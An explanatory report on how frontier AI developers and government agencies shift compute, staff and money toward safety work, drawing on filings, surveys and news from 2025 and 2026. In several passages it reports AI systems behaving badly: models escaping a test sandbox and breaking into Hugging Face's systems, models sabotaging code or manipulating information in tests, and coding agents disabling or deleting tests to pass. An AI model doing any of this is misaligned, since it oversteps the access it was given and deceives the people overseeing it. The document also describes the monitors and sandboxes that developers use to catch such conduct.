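# Reallocating AI developers' and government agencies' budgets toward safety work

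## What is moved, and who decides

Reallocation toward safety work means moving an organisation's existing money, computing power or staff from other uses to making AI systems safer or testing whether they are safe. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known), do this within their own budgets. A few government agencies do it with public money. In the United States that is mainly the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which began as the AI Safety Institute and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and in Britain it is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). All of them have other uses for these resources, so extra resources for safety come either from other work or from growth in their total resources.

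### What a developer spends on

A developer pays for compute, staff and data. Compute is the computing power used to train, study and run models. Data includes licensed text, the worked examples and ratings that paid experts write, and synthetic data. Models generate synthetic data, so most of the spending on it goes to compute.

Compute is by far the largest expense. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). The proportions look similar at two smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their finances when they went public. Compute made up about 57 percent of expenses at MiniMax and 62 percent at Z.ai, and staff 15 and 23 percent, according to figures for parts of 2025 compiled by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.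 Epoch AI had also used press reports to estimate Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion. Different accounting definitions may explain some of the gap of almost $3 billion, but it is still a reason to be cautious about outside estimates of these budgets.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) divides a developer's compute among three uses. Serving customers, or inference, means running a trained model to answer questions, write code or do other paid work. Capability research trains stronger models and tries out better methods. Safety research makes those models less likely to cause harm. All three compete for the same chips. For the calculations, Gan assumes that 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, but no developer has published a split like this.

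The closest thing to a published split comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on October 26. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers, at most $640 million to serving free users, and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The last two figures are the site's estimates. The $5.93 billion includes Anthropic's safety research but doesn't separate it from the other uses.

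### The kinds of safety work

Safety research is only part of safety work, which also takes in the daily running of protections.

Alignment research aims to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. In a typical task, researchers train a small model to hide a bad habit, then test whether a new technique can find the habit without hints. Evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, for example by counting how often it breaks into a sealed copy of a company network. Monitoring checks what a model does while it is in use. A second model might read each session of a coding agent and alert a person when the agent tries to switch off a test it cannot pass. Misuse safeguards are meant to stop people from using a model to cause harm, and the standard example is a filter that blocks requests for help with growing a dangerous virus. Security protects a model's weights,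 the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. One measure is to cap how much data can leave the servers in a day.

Alignment research needs scarce people and a good deal of experimental compute, while security relies more on engineers and hardware controls. Monitoring is a running cost that rises with use. OpenAI put it at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, with wide variation between workloads, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI. At that rate, a developer whose agents do twice as much work will spend about twice as much on monitoring, even if no one has decided to favour safety. Its total spending on safety can therefore rise while its spending on safety research stays the same.

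### Why compute is a budget in its own right

A safety team inside a developer can have enough money and still not have enough compute, because its leader cannot simply order chips.

Developers have to book much of their computing capacity years in advance, before they know how much their customers will use (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by November 10 Anthropic had signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Developers can also buy capacity at short notice, but Anthropic told investors that the $5.0 billion of short-term compute it used in the third quarter of 2026 cost significantly more than comparable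 compute under multi-year contracts. That purchase was the main reason an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

The stock of chips is close to fixed on any given day, and Anthropic says its customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. Suppose six researchers have two years of salary funding and a method they want to test on a large model, which would take a thousand chips for two weeks. Their salary budget doesn't give them access to those chips. Until somebody takes the chips from a product team or a capability experiment, the researchers can only read, write and work with toy models.

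Within the research budget, safety work competes mostly with experiments and other research rather than with one giant training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs for its released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. A manager could presumably free some of that compute without cancelling a flagship model, though the teams using it have their own reasons for keeping it.

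### Companies and agencies

In a company, a few executives can shift the budget toward safety work. Under the structure Anthropic proposed for its listing, its seven co-founders would control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would elect a majority of the board. Management, which Observer notes would still run the company day to day, decides how many chips the alignment team gets. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides compute among training, research and customers, according to Tom's Hardware.

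Executives at AI developers can change how chips and staff are used at once. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while it strengthened safeguards. Anthropic delayed the training of a powerful new model over security concerns. Neither was strictly a reallocation, since stopping a run does not by itself give the chips to a safety team. But both show what executives can order on their own authority, which was also the basis for the staff moves developers made in 2026. A developer with a seven-year chip lease can reassign the chips the same day, but it cannot easily turn the lease into salaries.

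A government agency has much less room to move money. The legislature decides in advance what the agency may do and how much it may spend on each purpose. In the United States, an agency starts drafting its request more than a year before the budget year opens. Congress then has to pass both a law that permits the programme (authorisation) and a law that gives it money (appropriation). If the head of an agency concludes in March that testing a new AI model matters more than renovating a laboratory, the agency can move the renovation money only within limits set by Congress.

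Government budgets are slower to change, but the public can usually look up how much money an agency received and what it was for, and an official who loses interest in a programme cannot quietly spend its money elsewhere. A company's executives can reverse a reallocation as quickly as they made it, and outsiders may never find out.

### Reallocation, growth and relabelling

An announcement that a developer is "doing more on safety" can mean several different things. For example, a hypothetical developer might start with a budget of $100 million, divided in Gan's proportions, with his 5 percent representing all its safety work.

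| | Customers | Capability research | Safety work | Total | Safety share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting budget ($ million) | 45 | 50 | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| After reallocation | 45 | 45 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| After growth | 92 | 100 | 8 | 200 | 4% |
| After relabelling | 45 | 47 | 8 | 100 | 8% |

Suppose a developer spends $5 million of its $100 million budget on safety work. Reallocation keeps the total budget fixed and moves money, say $5 million, from capability research to safety work. Growth can increase safety spending without cutting anything else. If the budget doubles and safety work gets $3 million more, the developer can truthfully announce a 60 percent increase in safety spending, even though safety's share has fallen from 5 to 4 percent. Relabelling changes only the accounts. If the developer starts counting as safety work a $3 million team that makes its model follow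 instructions more reliably, it can report a share of 8 percent although its staff and chips are doing the same work as before.

Growth on this scale is ordinary in the industry. Anthropic's accounts show the same effect for a different use of compute. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its compute spending on paying customers rose from $1.02 billion to $2.38 billion but fell from 44 percent to 27 percent of the compute bill, because the whole bill nearly quadrupled. A safety team whose compute only doubled over that year would have seen its share almost halve. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's 2026 compute budget at about $50 billion, roughly triple that of 2025. Growth can also benefit safety work if its share holds. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share provides twice as much compute after half a year.

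A safety share means little unless the reader knows what total it is a share of. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning future superintelligent systems. Each later purchase of chips therefore made the pledge a smaller share of OpenAI's total compute. In 2024 the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues asked for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, a total that excludes the cost of serving customers. Gan cites both figures, but converting one into the other requires data that developers mostly do not publish.

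Relabelling existing work as safety research need not be dishonest, because legitimate safety research can also advance capability. A method that makes a model do what its users want, for example, is plausibly both. Gan considers it harder to tell safety research from capability research than to tell training from inference, which cloud providers can already do. Anyone checking a claimed shift therefore needs to know which people and chips were moved to different work, as well as how the budget lines changed.

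### For and against moving more

The case for moving resources is that the risks are growing faster than the safeguards. Revenue and rivalry push developers to make their models more capable, while the incentive to make them safer is weaker, so safety work needs a deliberate decision. Some of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). That warning is weak evidence on its own, since companies list every conceivable danger in a prospectus. Two other pieces of evidence are more specific. In controlled tests, Anthropic's researchers have seen increasingly autonomous models sabotage code, assist fraud and manipulate information, according to Reuters. The company also said in November that it may "imminently" meet the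 definition of dramatically AI-accelerated progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that ties its safety measures to what its models can do. If AI is about to speed up capability research, a safety effort sized for last year's pace will fall behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for slower capability gains across the industry and wants developers to spend the time gained on safety research.

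One argument against moving compute to safety work is that developers would have less to sell. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 on $2.38 billion of compute for paying customers, or nearly seven dollars of revenue for each dollar of that compute. The last chip surely earns less than this average, but customers are already waiting, so taking capacity from them would mostly mean lost sales. Taking it from capability research instead risks losing ground to rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to competitors unless it gets AI to improve AI. The benefit to safety is also doubtful. Gan assumes that half of what a developer learns about safety needs no dedicated compute and that the other half has diminishing returns, so doubling safety research from 5 to 10 percent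 of compute speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The true figure could be higher or lower, since it depends on these modelling choices. In the extreme case where safety research teaches nothing, moving a little compute out of capability research increases the danger in his model, because each generation of risky models stays in use for longer.

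## How much goes to safety now, and why the figures disagree

Anthropic's estimate is the most direct figure for a developer's safety share. In September 2026, the company estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety. Gan, who cites the estimate, notes that it relies on best-effort labels for a single week. Outsiders have had to estimate the share from company accounts, staff numbers and lists of publications. The figures differ because each method measures safety against a different total, and because people disagree about which work counts as safety.

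### Compute

The figure covers only one week, so one large alignment experiment or a gap between two training runs could shift it considerably. Anthropic also has an interest in how the result looks. The figure is a share of research compute only. If research compute means all of the $5.93 billion that Tom's Hardware attributed to training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, 6 percent of it is about $360 million, or 4 percent of Anthropic's compute bill for the period and 2 percent of its revenue. The same estimate could therefore be reported as 6, 4 or 2 percent. The conversion is rough, since the labelled week may not have been typical and Anthropic may define research more narrowly.

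Anthropic's prospectus is the best source on the company's compute, but Gan had to take his safety figure from the separate September estimate. He uses the prospectus to show that paying customers' use accounted for at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 62 percent and 73 percent for everything else. Anthropic says in the prospectus that it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so it probably could not calculate safety's share of compute from its ordinary accounts.

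The 73 percent covers capability research, but also free users, internal use and safety research. It probably excludes some other safety work. For example, when a filter screens a paying customer's request for dangerous biology, an accountant would normally count the filter as a cost of serving that customer.

A document's audience also matters. thezvi thinks Anthropic's prospectus downplays the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. A company has a reason to make safety look cheap when writing for investors and substantial when answering a safety group's questionnaire.

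Safety's share of all compute also depends on how much of that compute goes to research. Gan cites estimates that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. If safety had received a constant 6 percent of research and development compute, its share of all compute would have dropped from 4.5 to 3 percent. Revenue is an even worse measure to compare safety spending against. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Safety spending fixed at 4 percent of compute would have fallen from 10 percent of revenue to about 2 percent over that period.

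### Company accounts

Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai separates research compute from inference.

| | Anthropic, 2025 (estimate) | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research and development compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
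| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | | 27% | 15% |

None of the three companies' accounts has a line for safety, and more detailed accounts of the same kind wouldn't add one, because they sort spending by what the company bought. The salary of an interpretability researcher, who studies what happens inside a model, is on the same line as the salary of an engineer who trains the next model. The experiments they run are both listed as research compute.

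The table helps explain why the share of staff working on safety differs from the share of money spent on it. Employee pay makes up 15 percent of MiniMax's expenses. If the company assigned a third of its employees to safety, their pay would take up only 5 percent of its budget, and the rest of its safety spending would depend on the chips it gave them.

Epoch AI had to infer the Anthropic column from a press report of the company's own "optimistic" projection for 2025. The projection was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, and Epoch AI added the two to get total expenses of $9.7 billion. The same report put training costs at $4.1 billion and the gross margin at 40 percent. That margin means 60 percent of revenue, or $2.7 billion, went to serving customers, and Epoch AI treated all of that as inference compute. Staff and everything else made up the remaining $2.9 billion.

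The prospectus later made it possible to check these estimates. Revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), so that input was nearly right. Epoch AI's two compute lines add up to $6.8 billion, about 7 percent below what Anthropic disclosed. Most of the gap in total expenses is therefore in the rest of the budget, which was estimated at $2.9 billion but was actually roughly $5.3 billion, perhaps partly because the projected loss left out depreciation. This part of the budget includes the pay of safety staff, so multiplying an outside estimate of Anthropic's staff costs by a guess at the proportion of safety researchers could give a figure that is far off even if the guess is good.

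### Staff

Companies rarely give safety headcounts, which look simpler than spending figures. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a twice-yearly assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In the July edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The grades cover things like published frameworks, outside testing and whistleblower protection, so a company's grade may not reflect how much it spends on safety.

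The survey behind the index came closer to measuring resources. It asked each company to name the teams that work mainly on technical safety research, separate immediate product safety from forward-looking research, and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff. Five companies returned the survey. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+" people in a Safety Center that works on product safety. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, Anthropic named four teams "and more", and Meta named two, all without staff numbers. No answer from Google DeepMind appears.

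Z.ai's reply could mean 11 people or 40, and it omits the company's total number of technical staff, so the only number available can't be converted into a share of that staff. xAI did not return the survey. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but that doesn't establish that none exists.

Even complete answers would not have measured safety work accurately, because under the survey's instructions companies were to count each person once, by primary team. That method would miss an engineer in a product group who spends two days a week on safety tests, and would count in full a safety researcher who spends half the year helping to ship a product. A headcount also leaves out compute, so a team of fifty that cannot get any looks the same as one with a large cluster.

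### Publications

Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) works around the companies' silence by counting what they publish. In January 2026, Finke collected the titles and dates of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. A language model, Gemini Flash 3, read each title and assigned probabilities that the publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to a yes or no, then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the probability that a publication was about safety changed over time.

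OpenAI's curve rose, Google DeepMind's rose slightly, and Anthropic's fell steadily. The fall surprised Finke, who concluded that Anthropic owes its reputation as the safety company mostly to its work around 2023. He also suggested another explanation, that Anthropic's product teams had begun to publish more.

Readers of a cross-post on the forum GreaterWrong found more serious faults. Finke's count missed a separate alignment blog where Anthropic publishes much of its safety work, so the decline may be partly due to that omission. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its Gemini language models, which lowers its safety share. One commenter argued that public data can't answer the question, because frontier developers seldom publish work that improves their main models but are often willing to publish safety work. If that is right, the method overstates the safety share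 at every company, and most of all at the most secretive ones. Finke accepted that the count needed a second version.

Publications are also a weak unit to count, as Finke acknowledges. A paper that took thirty people a year counts the same as a short post. He suggested weighting by the number of authors, which would help account for staff time but not compute. Of all the published measures, this count is probably the least informative about budgets, though it may reflect what each company wants to be known for.

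### What counts as safety work

Suppose every developer opened its books tomorrow. The shares would still disagree, because much of the work serves two purposes at once.

Training a model to follow instructions is the largest of these cases. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. The Future of Life Institute's survey gives RLHF as an example of immediate product safety, so a company could fairly report its whole RLHF team under that category. A stricter accountant might exclude work that a company would fund even if it cared only about sales, and that surely includes most RLHF.

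That test works less well for security. A company that cared only about sales would still protect its model weights, since a rival could otherwise copy an asset worth billions. It might not spend enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service. In principle only the extra protection is safety work, but the same locks, staff and network limits stop both rivals and spies, so invoices don't show the extra spending separately.

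Monitoring can serve both quality control and safety. OpenAI said in the survey that a frontier-class reasoning model, set to maximum effort, reviews the full history of its internal coding agents' sessions. The monitor raises an alert when an action may conflict with the user's intent or break company rules. Catching an agent about to delete the wrong files is quality control, while catching one hiding what it has done is safety work. Since monitoring can cost around a fifth as much as the inference it covers, counting it as safety spending may change the safety share by more than the entire safety research budget does.

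Tests for dangerous abilities raise a different difficulty, because other teams can use the results. To learn whether a model could dangerously speed up AI research, evaluators score its work on research tasks. The people who train models want the same scores to choose their next method. Gan represents this overlap by assuming that a unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability compute would. In his simulations, a regulator gained more from knowing whether this overlap existed than from knowing whether safety research was productive, because overlap changes how much delay and lost service a given safety rule causes.

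Published definitions don't settle these cases. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, treats safety, security and robustness as separate dimensions and puts protection against misuse under security. Under that scheme, spending on a filter that blocks requests for help with a virus counts as security spending. The Future of Life Institute's survey puts safety classifiers, which are the same sort of filter, under product safety.

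### One laboratory, three safety shares

If a hypothetical laboratory spends $1 billion a year in total, including compute, staff and offices, the share that counts as safety spending depends on the definition. The narrow definition covers only research into alignment and interpretability. The middle one adds testing, filters, monitoring and the security of model weights. The broad one includes anything with a plausible safety benefit.

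| Yearly spending ($ million) | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | | 10 | 10 |
| Misuse filters | | 20 | 20 |
| Monitoring of agents | | 30 | 30 |
| Security of model weights | | 20 | 20 |
| Training to follow instructions | | | 90 |
| General tests of ability | | | 25 |
| Company-wide computer security | | | 35 |
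| Total | 20 | 100 | 250 |
| Share of the $1 billion | 2% | 10% | 25% |

A critic can accurately quote 2 percent and the laboratory's press office 25 percent. Other methods would add to the spread. If the research team has 30 of the laboratory's 500 technical staff, a headcount would put safety at 6 percent, though the team gets 2 percent of the money. If the team wrote 12 of the 20 papers the laboratory published that year, because the capability teams keep their results secret, a paper count like Finke's would put safety at 60 percent.

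The choice of definition affects comparisons between companies most. A rival with the same budget might spend 4 percent on safety research under the narrow definition and only 15 percent under the broad one. It would look twice as committed as the first laboratory on the narrow measure and much less committed on the broad one. A ranking of developers by safety share therefore means little unless it uses the same definition for all of them.

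### Which figures an outsider could check

The financial totals are the most reliable numbers available. Auditors give an opinion on the annual accounts in a US prospectus, though usually not on half-year figures. Epoch AI cites pages in the listing documents for most of its MiniMax and Z.ai figures, so readers can check them. An auditor could verify Anthropic's compute spending but not its safety spending, because there is no safety figure to check.

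Headcounts would be the easiest safety figures to audit. An auditor could use a company's payroll and organisation chart to check a claim such as "80 of our 1,000 technical staff work mainly on safety" in a few days, provided the company had recorded beforehand which teams it counted as safety teams. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta face no technical obstacle to publishing the number the survey asked for.

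Compute is harder to audit because the software that schedules jobs on a cluster can record which team ran each job and for how long, but does not reliably record why. Gan concludes that developers do not yet keep the accounts an audit would need. To make an estimate like Anthropic's 6 percent auditable, a company would have to set its labels in advance, use them for a year rather than a week, and let an outsider reclassify a sample of jobs. A separate label for work with two purposes would help more than forcing each job into one category.

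Finke published his code and the model's classifications, so others can repeat his count exactly. That would confirm the arithmetic but wouldn't answer the objections.

Developers have recently been disclosing less. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI companies reveal, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with compute among the major gaps. When companies disclose so little, guesses can circulate as facts. Finke set out to test a ranking, common among people who work on AI safety, that puts Anthropic ahead of Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the resources each devotes to making AI go well. He described the ranking as a general belief and did not trace it to any financial accounts. A round percentage for the whole industry deserves the same suspicion, because calculating it would require figures that most developers do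 not release.

In its survey answers, OpenAI mentions a $25 billion commitment by the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to the company. This figure is misleading as a measure of OpenAI's safety spending, because it covers health and curing disease as well as making society more resilient to AI, and it isn't a share of the company's own budget.

Gan's assumed 5 percent could easily be misreported in the same way. It happens to be close to Anthropic's 6 percent, so a careless writer could present the two as independent measurements that agree. The two figures are also shares of different totals. Gan's 5 percent of all compute would be about 9 percent of research compute.

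## How developers move staff and compute to safety

A safety researcher who needs more chips ordinarily has to apply to the executives who allocate them, and competes with the company's other research projects. At OpenAI, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, helps decide which ideas get compute and has to rank about 300 projects, according to Core Memory's podcast interview with him, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Greg Brockman, the company's president, said in September 2026 that allocating compute was the hardest problem at OpenAI. He leaves decisions about research compute to Chen or to Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, according to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026).

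Brockman described this as a problem of allocating capital. A safety project probably starts at a disadvantage because its return can rarely be compared with that of a better coding model. If a company has enough chips for only the first 120 projects on its list, an alignment experiment ranked 150th gets none. Buying more chips may eventually provide enough for the experiment. If an executive instead moves the experiment up to 50th, it gets chips immediately, but another project loses them.

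Safety teams may still have to request compute after their company publicly pledges it. OpenAI pledged compute to its Superalignment team in 2023, but executives turned down the team's requests for more. People who spoke to the business magazine Fortune (2024) said that Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but a source told Fortune that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

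In 2026, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic initiated the shift toward safety. They stopped or delayed work on their strongest models and gave safety work priority in the use of some of their staff and systems.

### What triggers a move

OpenAI acted after two events. In July 2026, models it was testing for hacking skills escaped from their sandbox, a closed test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On August 7, OpenAI concluded from internal tests that it could not rule out a critical level of cyber risk in Astra, an unreleased model. "Critical" is a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. Astra was not involved in the breach, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

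OpenAI had written the threshold in advance, so it could tighten monitoring of Astra before the model had harmed anyone. After the breach, it had to halt work and then spend weeks defining security requirements that would have been more useful beforehand.

OpenAI had already gone through a similar process on a smaller scale. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes failures that staff saw during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Existing tests had missed these failures. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. In August it took the same steps with its main training runs.

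Anthropic's trigger is harder to identify. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its next model and move more staff to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the decision was not prompted by a security incident or a credible concern about one. But two months earlier, Amodei had given two reasons for slowing down. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. His other reason was the Hugging Face breach, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. In July, Anthropic had also disclosed three intrusions by its own models during safety tests.

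Anthropic's position changed quickly. In mid-August, when OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to Constantin. In November the non-profit evaluator METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV.

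David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, has criticised the company for fixing problems only when they emerge. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his essay in The Atlantic. OpenAI's response to Hugging Face fits his description, but its response to Astra fits less well because the company acted on test results for a model it had not released. Anthropic's November delay is a partial counterexample from another company, though it came after a summer of incidents across the industry.

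What triggers a reallocation also affects which safety work gets the resources. After a break-in, executives can easily see what better isolation would have prevented. Researchers whose alignment project is two years from results have no comparable event to cite.

### What stops

According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had always intended to act if capabilities outran safety. Brockman and Pachocki made similar statements. Pachocki normally helps allocate research compute, so the company presumably needed no new procedure to carry out the decision.

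OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post of August 18, gives the clearest account of the order in which work stopped. Immediately after the breach, the company paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. This covered a broad range of work, because an agent learning to repair software has to run it and an agent doing research has to look things up. OpenAI restored a limited, more secure way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume.

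OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at each task. If the task involves hacking and the model has tools, one attempt may be a real attack on a system outside the exercise. The company considered such runs among its riskiest because they combine strong models with access to tools, networks and sensitive systems.

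OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while researchers did smaller training runs and evaluations to see how the models behaved. It restarted the large run on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Many training and evaluation jobs involving Astra also had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure environments.

Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage of development, in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. The company also held back the launch of some models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and delayed the full internal deployment of one advanced model to test it further, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.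 Smaller-scale research and development continued.

Neither company stopped selling its existing models. Altman said OpenAI still expected to launch new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases, according to 刘 (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Because a company can keep earning revenue from current products during a pause, a short pause is much easier to afford than a cut in customers' compute.

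### What the delays cost

OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give an amount. The company was under financial pressure at the time. According to investor figures relayed by 刘, its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $12.3 billion in the second, while revenue rose 18 percent to $6.7 billion.

Anthropic's main loss from the delay is probably time. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is almost half its lead. And if METR's estimate is right, Anthropic makes about as much progress in six weeks of late 2026 as it did in twelve weeks a year earlier. The company won't lose all of that progress, since its smaller experiments continue and may improve the eventual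 training run.

Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WSOC-TV. One day's price change for a newly listed company is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the fear that a developer's share price will fall immediately if it slows down.

### Who gets the chips and the newest models

Postponing a training run frees the chips booked for it, but they don't necessarily go to a safety team. OpenAI used smaller runs and evaluations to gather evidence about alignment, which is safety work, but didn't disclose how many chips this work used. At Anthropic, the smaller-scale research that continued during the delay could include a lot of capability research.

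The delayed run may also involve only a small share of Anthropic's research compute. If final training runs take as small a share at Anthropic as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, most of Anthropic's research compute was never set aside for the delayed run, and capability teams can keep using it for experiments.

Executives can also favour safety work by changing the order in which teams get access to a scarce resource. When OpenAI had to move its research jobs into newly secured environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment jobs. Suppose 100 jobs are waiting, 20 of them safety work, and engineers can move ten a week. If the safety jobs go first, they are all running after two weeks, and the last capability job waits ten weeks. Safety teams gain weeks of working time without any change to the annual budget.

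Anthropic similarly plans to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on the capabilities of future systems. Security, alignment and other safety teams can use the model as soon as the company clears it for internal use. Amodei described this as an experiment that Anthropic might extend, and he wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Mathur.

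The safety teams gain more if the company clears the model quickly. If clearance takes ten days of the fortnight, they have only four days with the model before capability researchers get it. Capability researchers can still use the previous model during the fortnight, so they lose only the new model's improvement over it. Someone at Anthropic will also have to decide whether the exemption covers work with two purposes, such as testing how well the new model does AI research.

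### Which staff move

Before the November announcement, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports that they came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams. More than 100 others, including some senior technical team leaders, were to follow.

Staff who move to safety work can probably be useful quickly, because some of it is close to their old jobs. Anthropic is improving its reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises) and its pre-training data to make its models better aligned. An engineer who has built such environments already knows how a model might get a high score without doing the task. Inference engineers know how to run models on large clusters, and Anthropic needs people to set up clusters with much tighter access.

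The move is also harder to assess because the old and new jobs are similar. When an engineer repairs a coding task so that a model can no longer pass by deleting the tests, the model learns to cheat less and probably also learns to write better code. The engineer might have made the same repair on the old team. An outsider can't tell how much safety work the company gained without knowing what these employees stopped doing.

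Moving team leaders to safety work may matter more than a headcount shows. A leader can reorganise a project and bring experienced colleagues along, and their old capability team loses someone who was planning its next year.

In November, the next pre-training run was still waiting to start, so pre-training engineers had less to do and could be lent to safety work with relatively little disruption. Their old teams will probably want them back once the run starts.

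Other figures for these moves come from second-hand reports and are best treated as unconfirmed. According to these reports, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security, Chen put the share of compute OpenAI had shifted at 5 to 10 percent, and Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers in August. OpenAI's August post includes neither of the OpenAI figures, and the 5 to 10 percent could be a share of all the company's compute or only of its research compute.

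### Security and alignment

Much of the new work the two companies described in detail is security work. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for jobs that run model-written code. It has reduced standing access privileges, removed shared services that an attacker could use to move between systems, and added controls that cut risky jobs off from the internet. It is also investing in automated tests that continuously attack these boundaries.

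Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it is replacing outside software with its own, partly with help from Claude. A missing password rule and a flaw that exposes model weights would each count as one issue, so the total doesn't measure how much safer the company is.

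OpenAI's isolation is mainly meant to keep a model, or an attacker who has taken over one of its jobs, from reaching other systems, while Anthropic's restricted clusters are meant to stop outsiders from stealing model weights and the methods used to make them. Anthropic might have paid for some of this security for commercial reasons alone.

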